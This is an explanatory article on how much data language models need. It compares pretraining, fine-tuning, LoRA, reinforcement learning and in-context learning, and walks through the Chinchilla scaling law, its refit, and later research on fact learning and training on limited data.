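# Sample efficiency of language model pretraining compared with fine-tuning, LoRA, reinforcement learning and in-context learning

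## Five ways a language model learns, and three ways to count its data

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance from a stated starting point. The idea is hard to apply to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model that starts from nothing reads trillions of words before it is of much use, but the finished model can learn a new task from a few thousand worked examples, or from a document that someone pastes into its prompt. Researchers disagree about what this difference shows, and some of them are counting different things.

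### Next-token prediction and the loss

A language model processes text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Software called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Most of the six openly released models described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. Given any stretch of text, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

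A language model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In "Paris is in France", with each word as one token, a model might give "is" a probability of 1/4 after "Paris", "in" 1/8 after "Paris is", and "France" 1/2 after "Paris is in". With logarithms to base 2, the losses are 2, 3 and 1 bits, an average of 2 bits per token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. A model that spread its probability evenly over 250,624 tokens would have a loss of about 17.9 bits, which is roughly where an untrained network starts. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the loss is around 1 bit per token on the datasets that developers typically use, the same as if the model always gave the correct token a probability of 1/2.

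Training uses the loss to change the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The update pushes the correct token's score up with a strength proportional to one minus its probability. That is 7/8 for "in", which had a probability of 1/8, but only 1/2 for "France", which the model already gave even odds. The update pushes every other token's score down in proportion to the probability the model gave it, so if "a" had 1/4, the strength is 1/4. Backpropagation applies the chain rule from calculus layer by layer to calculate how much each weight affected these scores. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

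### What changes, and what the signal is

Pretraining is this procedure run from randomly initialised weights on a very large general corpus. Every weight can change, and every token provides a signal. In the largest K2-Horizon run, the model processed 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens, about 34 million tokens in total, before each update to the weights. The K2 Team ran 450,000 of these steps. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue text but has had no further training.

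Full fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining and can also change every weight, but it starts from the pretrained weights and uses a smaller, usually narrower dataset. Developers often compute the loss only on the answers in the dataset, so the model is trained to write the answers but not the questions.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the pretrained weights and adds a small trained correction to each large weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices. LoRA limits how the model can change but doesn't determine the training signal, so people use it with both the next-token loss and rewards.

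In reinforcement learning (RL), the model trains on its own attempts. In the K2 Team's version, which is typical, the model acts in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, a verifier scores the outcome, and the update makes successful actions more likely. One common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek-AI used for the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). In GRPO, the model answers the same question several times. Answers that score above the group's average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. The training signal is the score, and a single score may cover an answer thousands of tokens long. RL requires a way to recognise correct answers but no examples of them.

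In-context learning changes no weights. A user might put five sentences in a prompt, each with its translation, and then a sixth sentence without one. As the network processes the prompt, it computes activations, the intermediate values that depend on the input, and stores some of them for each token. The examples affect the translation of the sixth sentence only through the attention mechanism, which lets the network use these stored values when it processes later tokens. The model learns only from the text of the prompt, with no loss to minimise and no reward. If a new conversation doesn't include that text, the model no longer has what it learned from it.

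### A target and a starting point

We can't say which of these methods is the most sample-efficient without specifying a target and a starting point.

The number of examples needed for fine-tuning depends heavily on the task, even when the model and method stay the same. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, define a task's data efficiency as the number of labelled examples needed to reach a desired level of performance. They ran full fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately for 30 tasks from law, medicine, finance and other fields, using between 50 and 5,000 examples. The model reached human-level accuracy on some tasks with a few dozen examples, but needed thousands on others.

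Je and Raffel then reduce each task to one number. They rescale accuracy so that 0 is the model's performance before fine-tuning and 1 is the human level (or the best result they observed, if that was higher). They plot this against the number of examples on a logarithmic scale, and take the area under the curve, $A$. For prediction they approximate the curve by

$$f(x) = x^{p}, \qquad p = \frac{1-A}{A},$$

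where $x$ runs from 0 to 1 along the logarithmic scale. Suppose a task has an area of 0.8, which makes $p$ equal to 1/4. On the formula, about 8 examples take the model 70% of the way to the ceiling, and about 270 take it 90% of the way. The last tenth uses up the rest of the 5,000. The curve is a smooth approximation, so one shouldn't lean on the individual figures. But anyone who reports that this task "needs 8 examples" and anyone who reports that it "needs 5,000" could be describing the same experiment.

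The starting point is the model with everything it has already learned, which a test score measures poorly. Je and Raffel found that tasks with similar accuracy before fine-tuning could need very different amounts of data. For its RL experiments on mathematics, Thinking Machines Lab chose a Llama base model over the Qwen ones because Qwen's developers had included data in pretraining that improves mathematical performance, which makes it harder to tell what the model learns during RL alone. Samuel Knoche argues in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) that "sample efficiency" is poorly defined unless we specify the learner's priors, meaning what it already treats as likely before it sees the new data. The same architecture can need an enormous amount of data when training starts from random weights and very little when it starts from a strong base model.

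### Examples, tokens and bits

Suppose the target and the starting point are fixed. There is still the matter of what to count.

One can count a model's data in examples, tokens or bits. Examples are supplied from outside, such as documents, labelled answers, or problems with a way to check the answers. The token count covers all the text the model processes, including repeats and text it generates itself. Bits measure the information in the training signal.

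These counts can differ by a factor of thousands within a single run. In one of its RL experiments, Thinking Machines Lab trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems and sampled 32 answers to each, for a total of about 320,000 attempts. If we assume for simplicity that an attempt averages 1,000 tokens, the model processed about 320 million tokens. If each right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information, the rewards carried at most about 320,000 bits. The number of problems, tokens or bits is each a fair measure of how much data the run used.

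The conversions are different for ordinary text. A fine-tuning set in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) has 200,000 conversations, packed into 31,402 sequences of 8,192 tokens, which is about 257 million tokens, or nearly 1,300 per conversation. The loss covered only the assistant's replies, so only some of those tokens provided a training signal. The total loss over a first pass through a dataset gives an upper bound on the number of bits needed to memorise it. Thinking Machines Lab warns that this overstates the information a model needs to do better on new text, since much of what it would memorise is of no use elsewhere.

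Unlike the other two counts, the bit count also depends on the learner. In the example above, "Paris is in France" carried 6 bits of information for the model. After some training on that sentence, it would carry fewer, so a second reading would add as many tokens as the first but fewer bits. Repeating a text therefore doesn't change the count of outside examples, but it adds the same number of tokens and fewer bits each time.

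Token counts also depend on the tokenizer. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model with particular strength in Korean, gives a pretraining corpus of 12.5 trillion tokens. Its tokenizer was built to merge frequent sequences of several words into one token, and the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens under any of the tokenizers the developers compared it with. A 20% difference between two models' token counts may therefore reflect only a difference in tokenizers.

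People who work on AI disagree about which count is right. Knoche cites EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system that exceeded the human baseline on average across a set of Atari games after about two hours of real play, partly by reanalysing old experience and planning inside a learned model of the game. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to leaving such internal practice out of the count. His example is AlphaZero, which played 40 million games of chess against itself. Even if only 100 of those games had needed an outside simulator and the rest might as well have been "in its head", Byrnes would still want to know about the 40 million. He grants that reusing data is helpful and important for someone with plenty of computing power and little data, but he thinks it is mostly irrelevant when comparing machines with people. Dwarkesh Patel also counts attempts in *The data black hole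 at the center of AI* (2026). He compares a student, who might practise a textbook problem once or twice, with GRPO, which has the model generate hundreds to thousands of answers per task.

Byrnes's distinction seems right. The count of outside examples measures how much data the learner was supplied with, and the count of tokens measures how much it practiced. A comparison is misleading when the writer uses one count for the machine and the other for whatever it is being measured against.

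*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) pretrained a model entirely on sequences from artificial "languages", with a new language for every sequence. The model then learned to predict natural language from context. If we count only natural-language text, it needed no data before the prompt, although it had already processed a great many artificial-language tokens.

### Computation and parameters

Sample efficiency differs from compute efficiency, which is how little arithmetic a learner needs to reach the target. Two models can have similar sample efficiency but very different compute efficiency. The K2 Team trained a 32-billion-parameter model and a sparse model, which uses about a seventh as many parameters on each token, on the same 22 trillion tokens. Late in pretraining, the sparse model scored 1.2 to 3.7 points lower on four standard benchmarks, so it learned nearly as much from the same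 data with far less arithmetic per token.

A model can also use more computation to learn from less data. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that periodically stop and run a stretch of their context through the network again. On unfamiliar code, models that made two or four passes matched the loss of an ordinary model with 16,000 tokens of context while using 2.10 and 2.39 times fewer tokens, respectively. Training them took roughly two or four times as much computation, so a company that pays for computing and has plenty of text might reasonably choose not to use this method.

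LoRA uses less computation than full fine-tuning because it keeps the original weight matrices frozen. For each matrix, full fine-tuning does three large multiplications per token: one to compute the output, one to pass the error signal back to earlier layers, and one to work out how the matrix should change. LoRA skips the third. Its two thin matrices add a little work back, and Thinking Machines Lab puts the total at slightly more than two thirds of the computation full fine-tuning needs per pass. This saving alone doesn't show whether LoRA needs fewer examples.

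Parameter efficiency is how few weights a method has to train. A method could train very few weights and still need as many examples as full fine-tuning. The smallest possible LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million trainable parameters, less than one two-thousandth of the model's total, so it takes little storage and is easy to swap in and out.

### Typical amounts

The table gives amounts from recent work, and two more sources help show the range for pretraining. *Kimi K2* (2025), a report from the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives 15.5 trillion tokens for a model with a trillion parameters. At the low end, *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes two small models that a single researcher built from scratch, each pretrained on about 0.8 trillion tokens.

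| Method | Supplied from outside | Processed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A general corpus of text and code, some of it synthetic | 0.8 trillion tokens (Vollmer); 15.5 trillion (*Kimi K2*); 15.1 trillion for the largest model and 21.9 trillion for four others (*K2-Horizon*); 32 to 33 trillion (*DeepSeek-V4*) |
| Full fine-tuning | 50 to 5,000 labelled examples for one task (Je and Raffel); 200,000 conversations for general use (*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*) | About 257 million tokens for one pass through the 200,000 conversations |
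| LoRA | 10,000 reasoning examples in one small experiment (Thinking Machines Lab) | The same as full fine-tuning on the same data |
| Reinforcement learning | About 10,000 mathematics problems (Thinking Machines Lab) | 320,000 attempts in that experiment; 5.3 million for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
| In-context learning | Anything from one example to a long document | 16,000 tokens in the comparison by Lee and colleagues; up to 1 million in *DeepSeek-V4* |

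The companies with the strongest models rarely publish their token counts, so the available figures are rough estimates. Patel puts the number for frontier models between tens and hundreds of trillions of tokens.

The fine-tuning row describes research experiments and modest training runs. Developers of large general-purpose models use far more data. The K2 Team used 330 billion tokens in the final round of supervised fine-tuning for its largest model, about two fifths of what Vollmer used to pretrain a model from scratch.

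## The Chinchilla experiments: why training from scratch takes so many tokens

In 2022, DeepMind researchers measured how a language model's loss depends on its number of parameters and the number of tokens it trains on. They summarised the results in a formula now called the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model DeepMind built to test it. The formula can be used to estimate how many tokens a randomly initialised model needs to reach a given loss, and how many fewer a bigger model would need, but it doesn't explain why training takes trillions of tokens.

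### More than 400 training runs

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can double the size of a model only by halving the amount of text. To find the best trade-off, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models. These ranged from 70 million to 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

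"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" describes an experiment with nine fixed compute budgets. Within each budget, models of many sizes were trained, with smaller models given more text so that every run used the same amount of compute. The final loss was lowest at an intermediate size. The smallest models had too few parameters to make good use of their text, and the largest had seen too little text. As the budget grew, the best number of parameters and the best number of tokens rose at about the same rate. Two other ways of analysing the runs gave similar answers. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter, so a developer who doubles the size of a model should also double the text.

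Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended in 2020 that developers with ten times the computing budget make the model 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Developers lower it gradually over a run. The OpenAI researchers had used some losses measured partway through long runs, when the rate was still high, and this made training on less text look less effective than it is.

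To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget that DeepMind had used for Gopher. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla is a quarter of the size, with 70 billion parameters, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Large runs are expensive, and this was the only such comparison at full scale.

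The Chinchilla paper estimates that a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on about 20 billion tokens, and one with a trillion parameters on about 21 trillion. So training takes trillions of tokens partly because the models are very large. A trillion-parameter model trained on less text would still be useful, but its developer could have reached a lower loss for the same money with a smaller model trained on more text.

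### The formula and its refit

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to the final losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other five letters on the right are constants fitted to the runs. $L$ is the loss in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A nat is about 1.44 bits.

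$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited data. Most sentences could continue in several ways, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss. The parameter term, $A/N^{\alpha}$, is the extra loss from the model's limited size. The data term, $B/D^{\beta}$, is the extra loss from limited training. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute it to the model having seen only a sample of the language and having taken only a finite number of training steps. In a single pass through fresh text, each new token adds to both the sample and the training, so the formula can't show which of the two a model is short of.

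Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from a chart in the original paper, reading each run's size and computation from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. The published constants fitted these points badly. One cause was rounding. Cutting $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The other was that the program searching for the best constants stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed.

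| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| $\beta$ | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Increase in tokens that halves the data term, $2^{1/\beta}$ | About 12-fold | About 7-fold |

The refit is the better guide because it gives about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, while the original constants imply about 70, which contradicts both that ratio and the valley experiments. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reanalyzed the same chart with a more precise method and confirmed that parameters and tokens should grow together, although with an error margin more than forty times as wide as the original. The refit also has wide margins. Its standard error on $B$ is about 1,300, and for the largest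 training budgets the best ratio could be anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

For Chinchilla's parameter and token counts, the refit gives a loss of 1.97 nats, made up of 1.82 for $E$, 0.081 for the parameter term and 0.075 for the data term. Halving the data term would take about 9.3 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, and would lower the total loss by less than 2%. Halving it again would take about 62 trillion tokens.

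### What unlimited parameters could save

A bigger model reaches the same loss with fewer tokens. The formula puts a limit on how far a developer can push this.

Start with a compute-optimal model, meaning one with the lowest loss for its training budget. Make it 1% bigger and train it on 1% fewer tokens, which leaves the computation unchanged. The parameter term shrinks by about $\alpha$ per cent and the data term grows by about $\beta$ per cent. These changes must cancel, since otherwise we could lower the loss by moving in one direction or the other. So at the optimum

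$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

which makes the parameter term $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term. The whole loss above $E$ is then $1+\beta/\alpha$ times the data term.

Now give the model unlimited parameters. The parameter term vanishes, and the data term can grow to take its place without raising the loss. If $D'$ is the number of tokens that the unlimited model needs,

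$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The saving is about 8.5-fold with the original constants and about 7-fold with the refit, so the choice of fit makes little difference. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five outlying runs, in which the models were trained on very little text for their size. Including them raises $\beta$ to 0.45 but only lowers the saving to about 6.4-fold. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives a rounder figure of about 10-fold in an argument about human learners.

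This limit depends on the standard recipe, in which the model sees each piece of text about once. Hoffmann and colleagues trained for less than one epoch in all the runs they analysed, and other recipes can change the law. The derivation also assumes that the parameter term and the data term can be added together, even for models far larger than any in the experiments. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses a different formula for training with repeated data, in which the benefit of extra parameters depends on how much unique text there is. Finally, the limit applies only when the original model is compute-optimal. A model that is small for the amount of text it trained on has a large parameter term, so making it larger could save much more.

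### Why each new token helps less

The Chinchilla formula describes diminishing returns but doesn't explain them. One explanation is that text contains many rare patterns. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that predicting text requires a very long list of separate skills and facts, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. If we rank the quanta from most to least used, the $k$th one is needed with frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+s)}$, where $s$ is a positive constant. The model learns each quantum only after seeing it a fixed number of times in the training data.

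With $D$ examples, the model learns every quantum down to a rank $n$ that grows as $D^{1/(1+s)}$. The removable loss comes from the quanta it has not yet learned, and shrinks as $n^{-s}$. It therefore follows a power law in the data, falling as $D^{-s/(1+s)}$. If $s$ is 0.4, learning twice as many quanta takes about 2.6 times as much data. The new quanta are rarer than the old ones, so learning them reduces the removable loss by only about a quarter.

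Michaud and colleagues showed that this can happen by training a network on 500 small logic tasks with frequencies of this kind. The network learned each task fairly suddenly, but the average loss across tasks followed a smooth power law. The evidence from real language models is much weaker. The researchers sorted 10,000 token predictions from a very small model into groups that seemed to use the same skill. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 expected from the theory, and they estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. They say their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

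Their theory implies that Chinchilla's data exponent should equal $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, or about 0.26 with the refit's value of $\alpha$, but the fitted exponent is 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds, more generally, that the theory predicts scaling with parameters well but usually predicts slower progress over training than networks make. The long tail of rare patterns is surely real, but this account of how it produces the power law remains a conjecture. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar list of subtasks from more basic assumptions and suggests that networks learn many of them gradually and in parallel.

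*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theory that could be tested more directly, based on how far back in a text a model can find useful context. Words that are close together are strongly related, and the relation weakens with distance. Suppose its strength falls as $n^{-\delta}$ for tokens that are $n$ apart. In a sample of $D$ tokens, the random noise in any measured correlation is about $D^{-1/2}$, so a relation can be detected only up to a distance of about $D^{1/(2\delta)}$. More context makes the next token easier to predict, but again with diminishing returns, and the loss falls as $n^{-\gamma}$ when $n$ tokens of context are usable. Together, these imply that the loss should fall as $D^{-\gamma/(2\delta)}$.

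They measured $\gamma$ and $\delta$ separately instead of fitting them to the learning curves. For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, $\delta$ is 0.88, so doubling the usable distance takes about 3.4 times as much text. The predicted exponent for the loss is 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. Small models trained from scratch on each dataset followed curves consistent with these predictions.

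That is a real but limited test, because the usable distance in these experiments only reached a few tens of tokens, while large models work with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. The exponents don't explain Chinchilla's 0.37 either. Hoffmann and colleagues subtract a floor, $E$, before taking the power law, whereas Cagnetta and colleagues leave the floor in when they fit the loss, which makes a curve look flatter.

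Cagnetta and colleagues also don't think the statistics of language determine how much data every learner needs. In simple artificial languages, a different kind of network needed less data than their theory allows, because its design included the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. They leave open whether an undiscovered method could have a better exponent on real text. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about explanations that start from power laws in the data. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, its experiments found that the loss followed a power law even when the data came from random walks on graphs and had no obvious power law.

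Unpredictable text probably slows learning as well. On the refit, $E$ makes up about 92% of Chinchilla's loss, although nobody can measure $E$ directly and the figure depends on the formula having the right form. Michaud and colleagues found that in a family of small models, token losses near zero were by far the most common, and most of the average loss came from a minority of tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits. A token that nobody could predict, such as the surname of a new character, changes the weights a lot, but mostly at random. The model has to average over many surnames before it gives each one a sensible probability. This explanation seems right, but none of these experiments measured how much unpredictable text contributes to the data exponent.

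### How often a model must see a fact

Researchers can run clean experiments on facts in the long tail because they can invent a fact and control how often it appears. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining partly trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Every 100 steps, they inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. The probability of the correct phrase jumped after each passage, then fell as the model trained on other text. A model learns a fact when these gains build up faster than they fade.

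The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one. Checkpoints trained on 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens all gained about the same amount, so more pretraining didn't increase the gain over that range. The comparison doesn't cover the earliest stage of training, but the smaller model's first checkpoint was much less stable than its later ones, which suggests that some pretraining does help.

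Chang and colleagues also suggest that there is a threshold frequency below which a model will never learn a fact, however long it trains, because each gain fades before the fact comes up again. They estimate that a gain in the larger model would fade completely after somewhere between 70 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens. But they followed the models for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure, so the estimate is a long extrapolation and the threshold is a hypothesis.

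Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) found a similar result in models with 360 million parameters whose pretraining text included invented facts. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

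These numbers help explain why pretraining takes trillions of tokens. If a fact appears once in every 10 billion tokens, a model needs 10 trillion tokens to train on it 1,000 times.

But models don't always need 1,000 exposures. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), models with 1 billion parameters began to repeat passages word for word after about 64 exposures, those with 3 billion after about 32, and those with 8 billion after about 16. Reciting a passage is easier than using a fact in a new context, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the ones for biographies.

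How readily a model learns a fact also depends on the text mixed in with it. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed 320,000 invented biographies with ordinary web pages and trained a model with 70 million parameters. When biographies made up 20% of the text, the model learned almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. When they made up more than 30%, accuracy began to climb in runs where each biography appeared only about 350 to 450 times. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which training devotes to whatever lowers the average loss the most. When biographies are too small a share of the text, learning the web pages lowers the loss more. One remedy they tested was to remove some biographies so that the rest appeared more often, and the model then memorised more biographies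 in total.

Allen-Zhu and Li saw a similar effect. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 exposures per fact as they did without the junk. When a special marker was put in front of the useful text, they stored half as much. The facts and the number of exposures were the same, so a good part of the apparent inefficiency came from how the data was arranged.

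The pattern looks the same in real training data, where nobody controls how often each fact appears. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency strongly predicts whether a model can recall it, and that this relationship appears early in training. The experiments with invented facts are stronger evidence, because common facts in real data may be easier to learn for other reasons. Nobody has yet shown that learning facts accounts for the exponents in the Chinchilla formula.

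### Training past the optimum

The Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best for a developer who only cares about the cost of training. Most developers also have to run the model for millions of users, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so that a model that is cheap to run also reaches a low loss.

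The K2 Team, for instance, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 22 trillion tokens, or nearly 700 per parameter. According to the refit, a compute-optimal model with the same loss would have about 113 billion parameters, but training it would take only about 2 trillion tokens and about a third of the computation. The extra 20 trillion tokens allowed the K2 Team's model to be less than a third of the size. These figures are only illustrative, because the refit's constants come from DeepMind's data and 2022 models, and the K2 Team used different text and methods.

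Published token counts can therefore be higher than a given loss requires, here by a factor of about 11. Starting from the 32-billion-parameter model, the formula implies that unlimited parameters would reduce the tokens needed by a factor of about 77 instead of 7, because so much of that model's remaining loss comes from its small size.

### When is a model functional?

The formula can estimate how many tokens a model needs to reach a particular loss, but not how many it needs before it works at all. Small differences in loss can matter a great deal. On the refit, Chinchilla's loss is 1.97 nats, about 1.3% lower than Gopher's 2.00, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. A model of Chinchilla's size would match Gopher's loss after about 630 billion tokens, so more than half of Chinchilla's training text was needed for the final 1.3% reduction in loss.

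The loss is also an average, and individual abilities don't all follow it. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. When Michaud and colleagues compared models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens improved over several sizes, but on some it dropped suddenly at one size. In their theory, an ability that depends on a single quantum appears suddenly, while one that depends on many quanta of different frequencies improves gradually. They had only one training run at each size, so some of the sudden drops may be due to chance.

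If the long-tail explanation is broadly right, a model should be able to write grammatical English long before it can answer questions about minor historical figures, because every page is an example of grammar but very few pages mention any one of those figures. The number of tokens needed to make a model functional would then depend on its use. Training could stop early for a model that only tidies up sentences, but a model used as a reference work would need trillions of tokens.

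## Training on 200 million tokens with unlimited compute

Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the best way to use a fixed amount of compute when text is plentiful. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, instead sought the lowest possible loss from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They cite estimates that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows by about 3%. Their results also bear on why pretraining takes so much data. Part of the reason may be language itself, but part may be that developers designed the training recipe to save compute.

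### Repeating the text until it hurts

Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens from DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages, and measured the loss on other pages from the same collection. The models had 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, up to 140 times the 10 million that the Chinchilla ratio gives for that much text, and each made several passes over the text.

Repetition works well up to a point. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes through a dataset were nearly as good as fresh text, and that returns fell off rapidly after about 40, according to the summary in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They replaced the token count in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data,

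$$\hat{D} = U\left[1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right],$$

where $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ is the number of passes after the first, and $R^{*}$ is a fitted constant. The first few repeats count almost in full, but no number of repeats can push the effective amount above $U(1+R^{*})$.

Extra passes can increase the loss, though under this formula they never do. When Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model for more passes, the loss fell and then rose. Making the model bigger didn't help, since the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million one even after they tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for each size. The best loss they got from this standard recipe was 3.75 nats. The models were overfitting, meaning they learned quirks of the training pages that don't recur elsewhere.

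Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put a number on the damage. They trained hundreds of models for up to 16 passes and added a penalty to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest version the penalty is

$$P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U},$$

where $P$ is a fitted constant and $N$ is the number of parameters. Repeated tokens still count in full towards the data term, but every repeat also adds to the penalty, and adds more when the model is large for its text. To test a fuller version of the formula, they took 250 million unique tokens and a fixed compute budget. The plain Chinchilla formula, with repeats counted as fresh text, favours a 280-million-parameter model and 12 passes. Theirs favours 700 million parameters and 5 passes, and the model they trained that way reached a loss of 3.13 nats, compared with 3.23 for the other.

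### Weight decay at thirty times the usual value

Kim and colleagues removed most of the overfitting with weight decay, a common form of regularisation that shrinks every weight at each update by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight-decay setting. At a learning rate of 0.001, the usual setting of 0.1 removes 0.01% of each weight per step. The best setting for their two largest models was 3.2, which removes 0.32% at the same learning rate. If nothing else changed it, a weight would halve in about 220 steps at 3.2, compared with about 6,900 at 0.1.

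A weight therefore stays large only if the text keeps pushing it in the same direction. A pattern shared by many pages pushes it constantly, but a quirk of a single page does so only when that page is repeated. This is the usual explanation for why weight decay helps, and it fits these results, although Kim and colleagues measured the loss, not what the models forgot.

With weight decay tuned for each size, the models could make twice as many passes as before, and the loss fell every time the model got bigger. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

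$$L(N) = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}},$$

with $N$ in billions of parameters. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the standard recipe would with 2.09 times as much text. For an infinitely large model, with a loss of 3.43, the figure would be 2.29.

Lovelace and colleagues found that a heavy weight decay of 1.0 cut their penalty coefficient by about 70% but raised the loss at every compute budget when the model read its text only once. It lowered the loss only when there was enough compute for several passes. With 250 million unique tokens and about three times the compute at which they expected the two settings to perform equally, heavy weight decay gave a loss of 3.01 nats, compared with 3.14 for the usual setting. Light weight decay is therefore a sensible choice for a developer with plenty of fresh text, and at least this part of pretraining's need for data comes from saving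 computation.

The exponent of 1.02 is also three times Chinchilla's 0.34. With an exponent of 1.02, halving the extra loss from a model's limited size takes about twice as many parameters, compared with nearly eight times as many in the Chinchilla formula.

The exact figure might change with more runs, because Kim and colleagues fitted three constants to only four model sizes. But the scaling law clearly depends on the training recipe. With ordinary weight decay, training on the same text gave no steady improvement as model size increased over the same range. The roughly sevenfold limit on what unlimited parameters can save, which follows from Chinchilla's exponents, therefore holds only for Chinchilla's training recipe.

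### Averaging several models

Another way to use more compute is to train several models on the same text, each with its own random starting weights and data order, and average their predictions. Suppose two models assign probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the correct token. Their losses are 1 and 3 bits, which average to 2 bits. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 5/16, for a loss of only about 1.7 bits. Kim and colleagues average the models' scores before converting them into probabilities, which has a similar effect.

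Part of each model's error comes from randomness in its training run, and averaging the outputs of several models cancels the errors they don't share. If those errors were independent, the extra loss they cause would shrink roughly in proportion to one over the number of models, and Kim and colleagues found something close to this. For models with 300 million parameters, the fitted limit on loss as the number of models grows was 3.34. An ensemble of three beat 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size.

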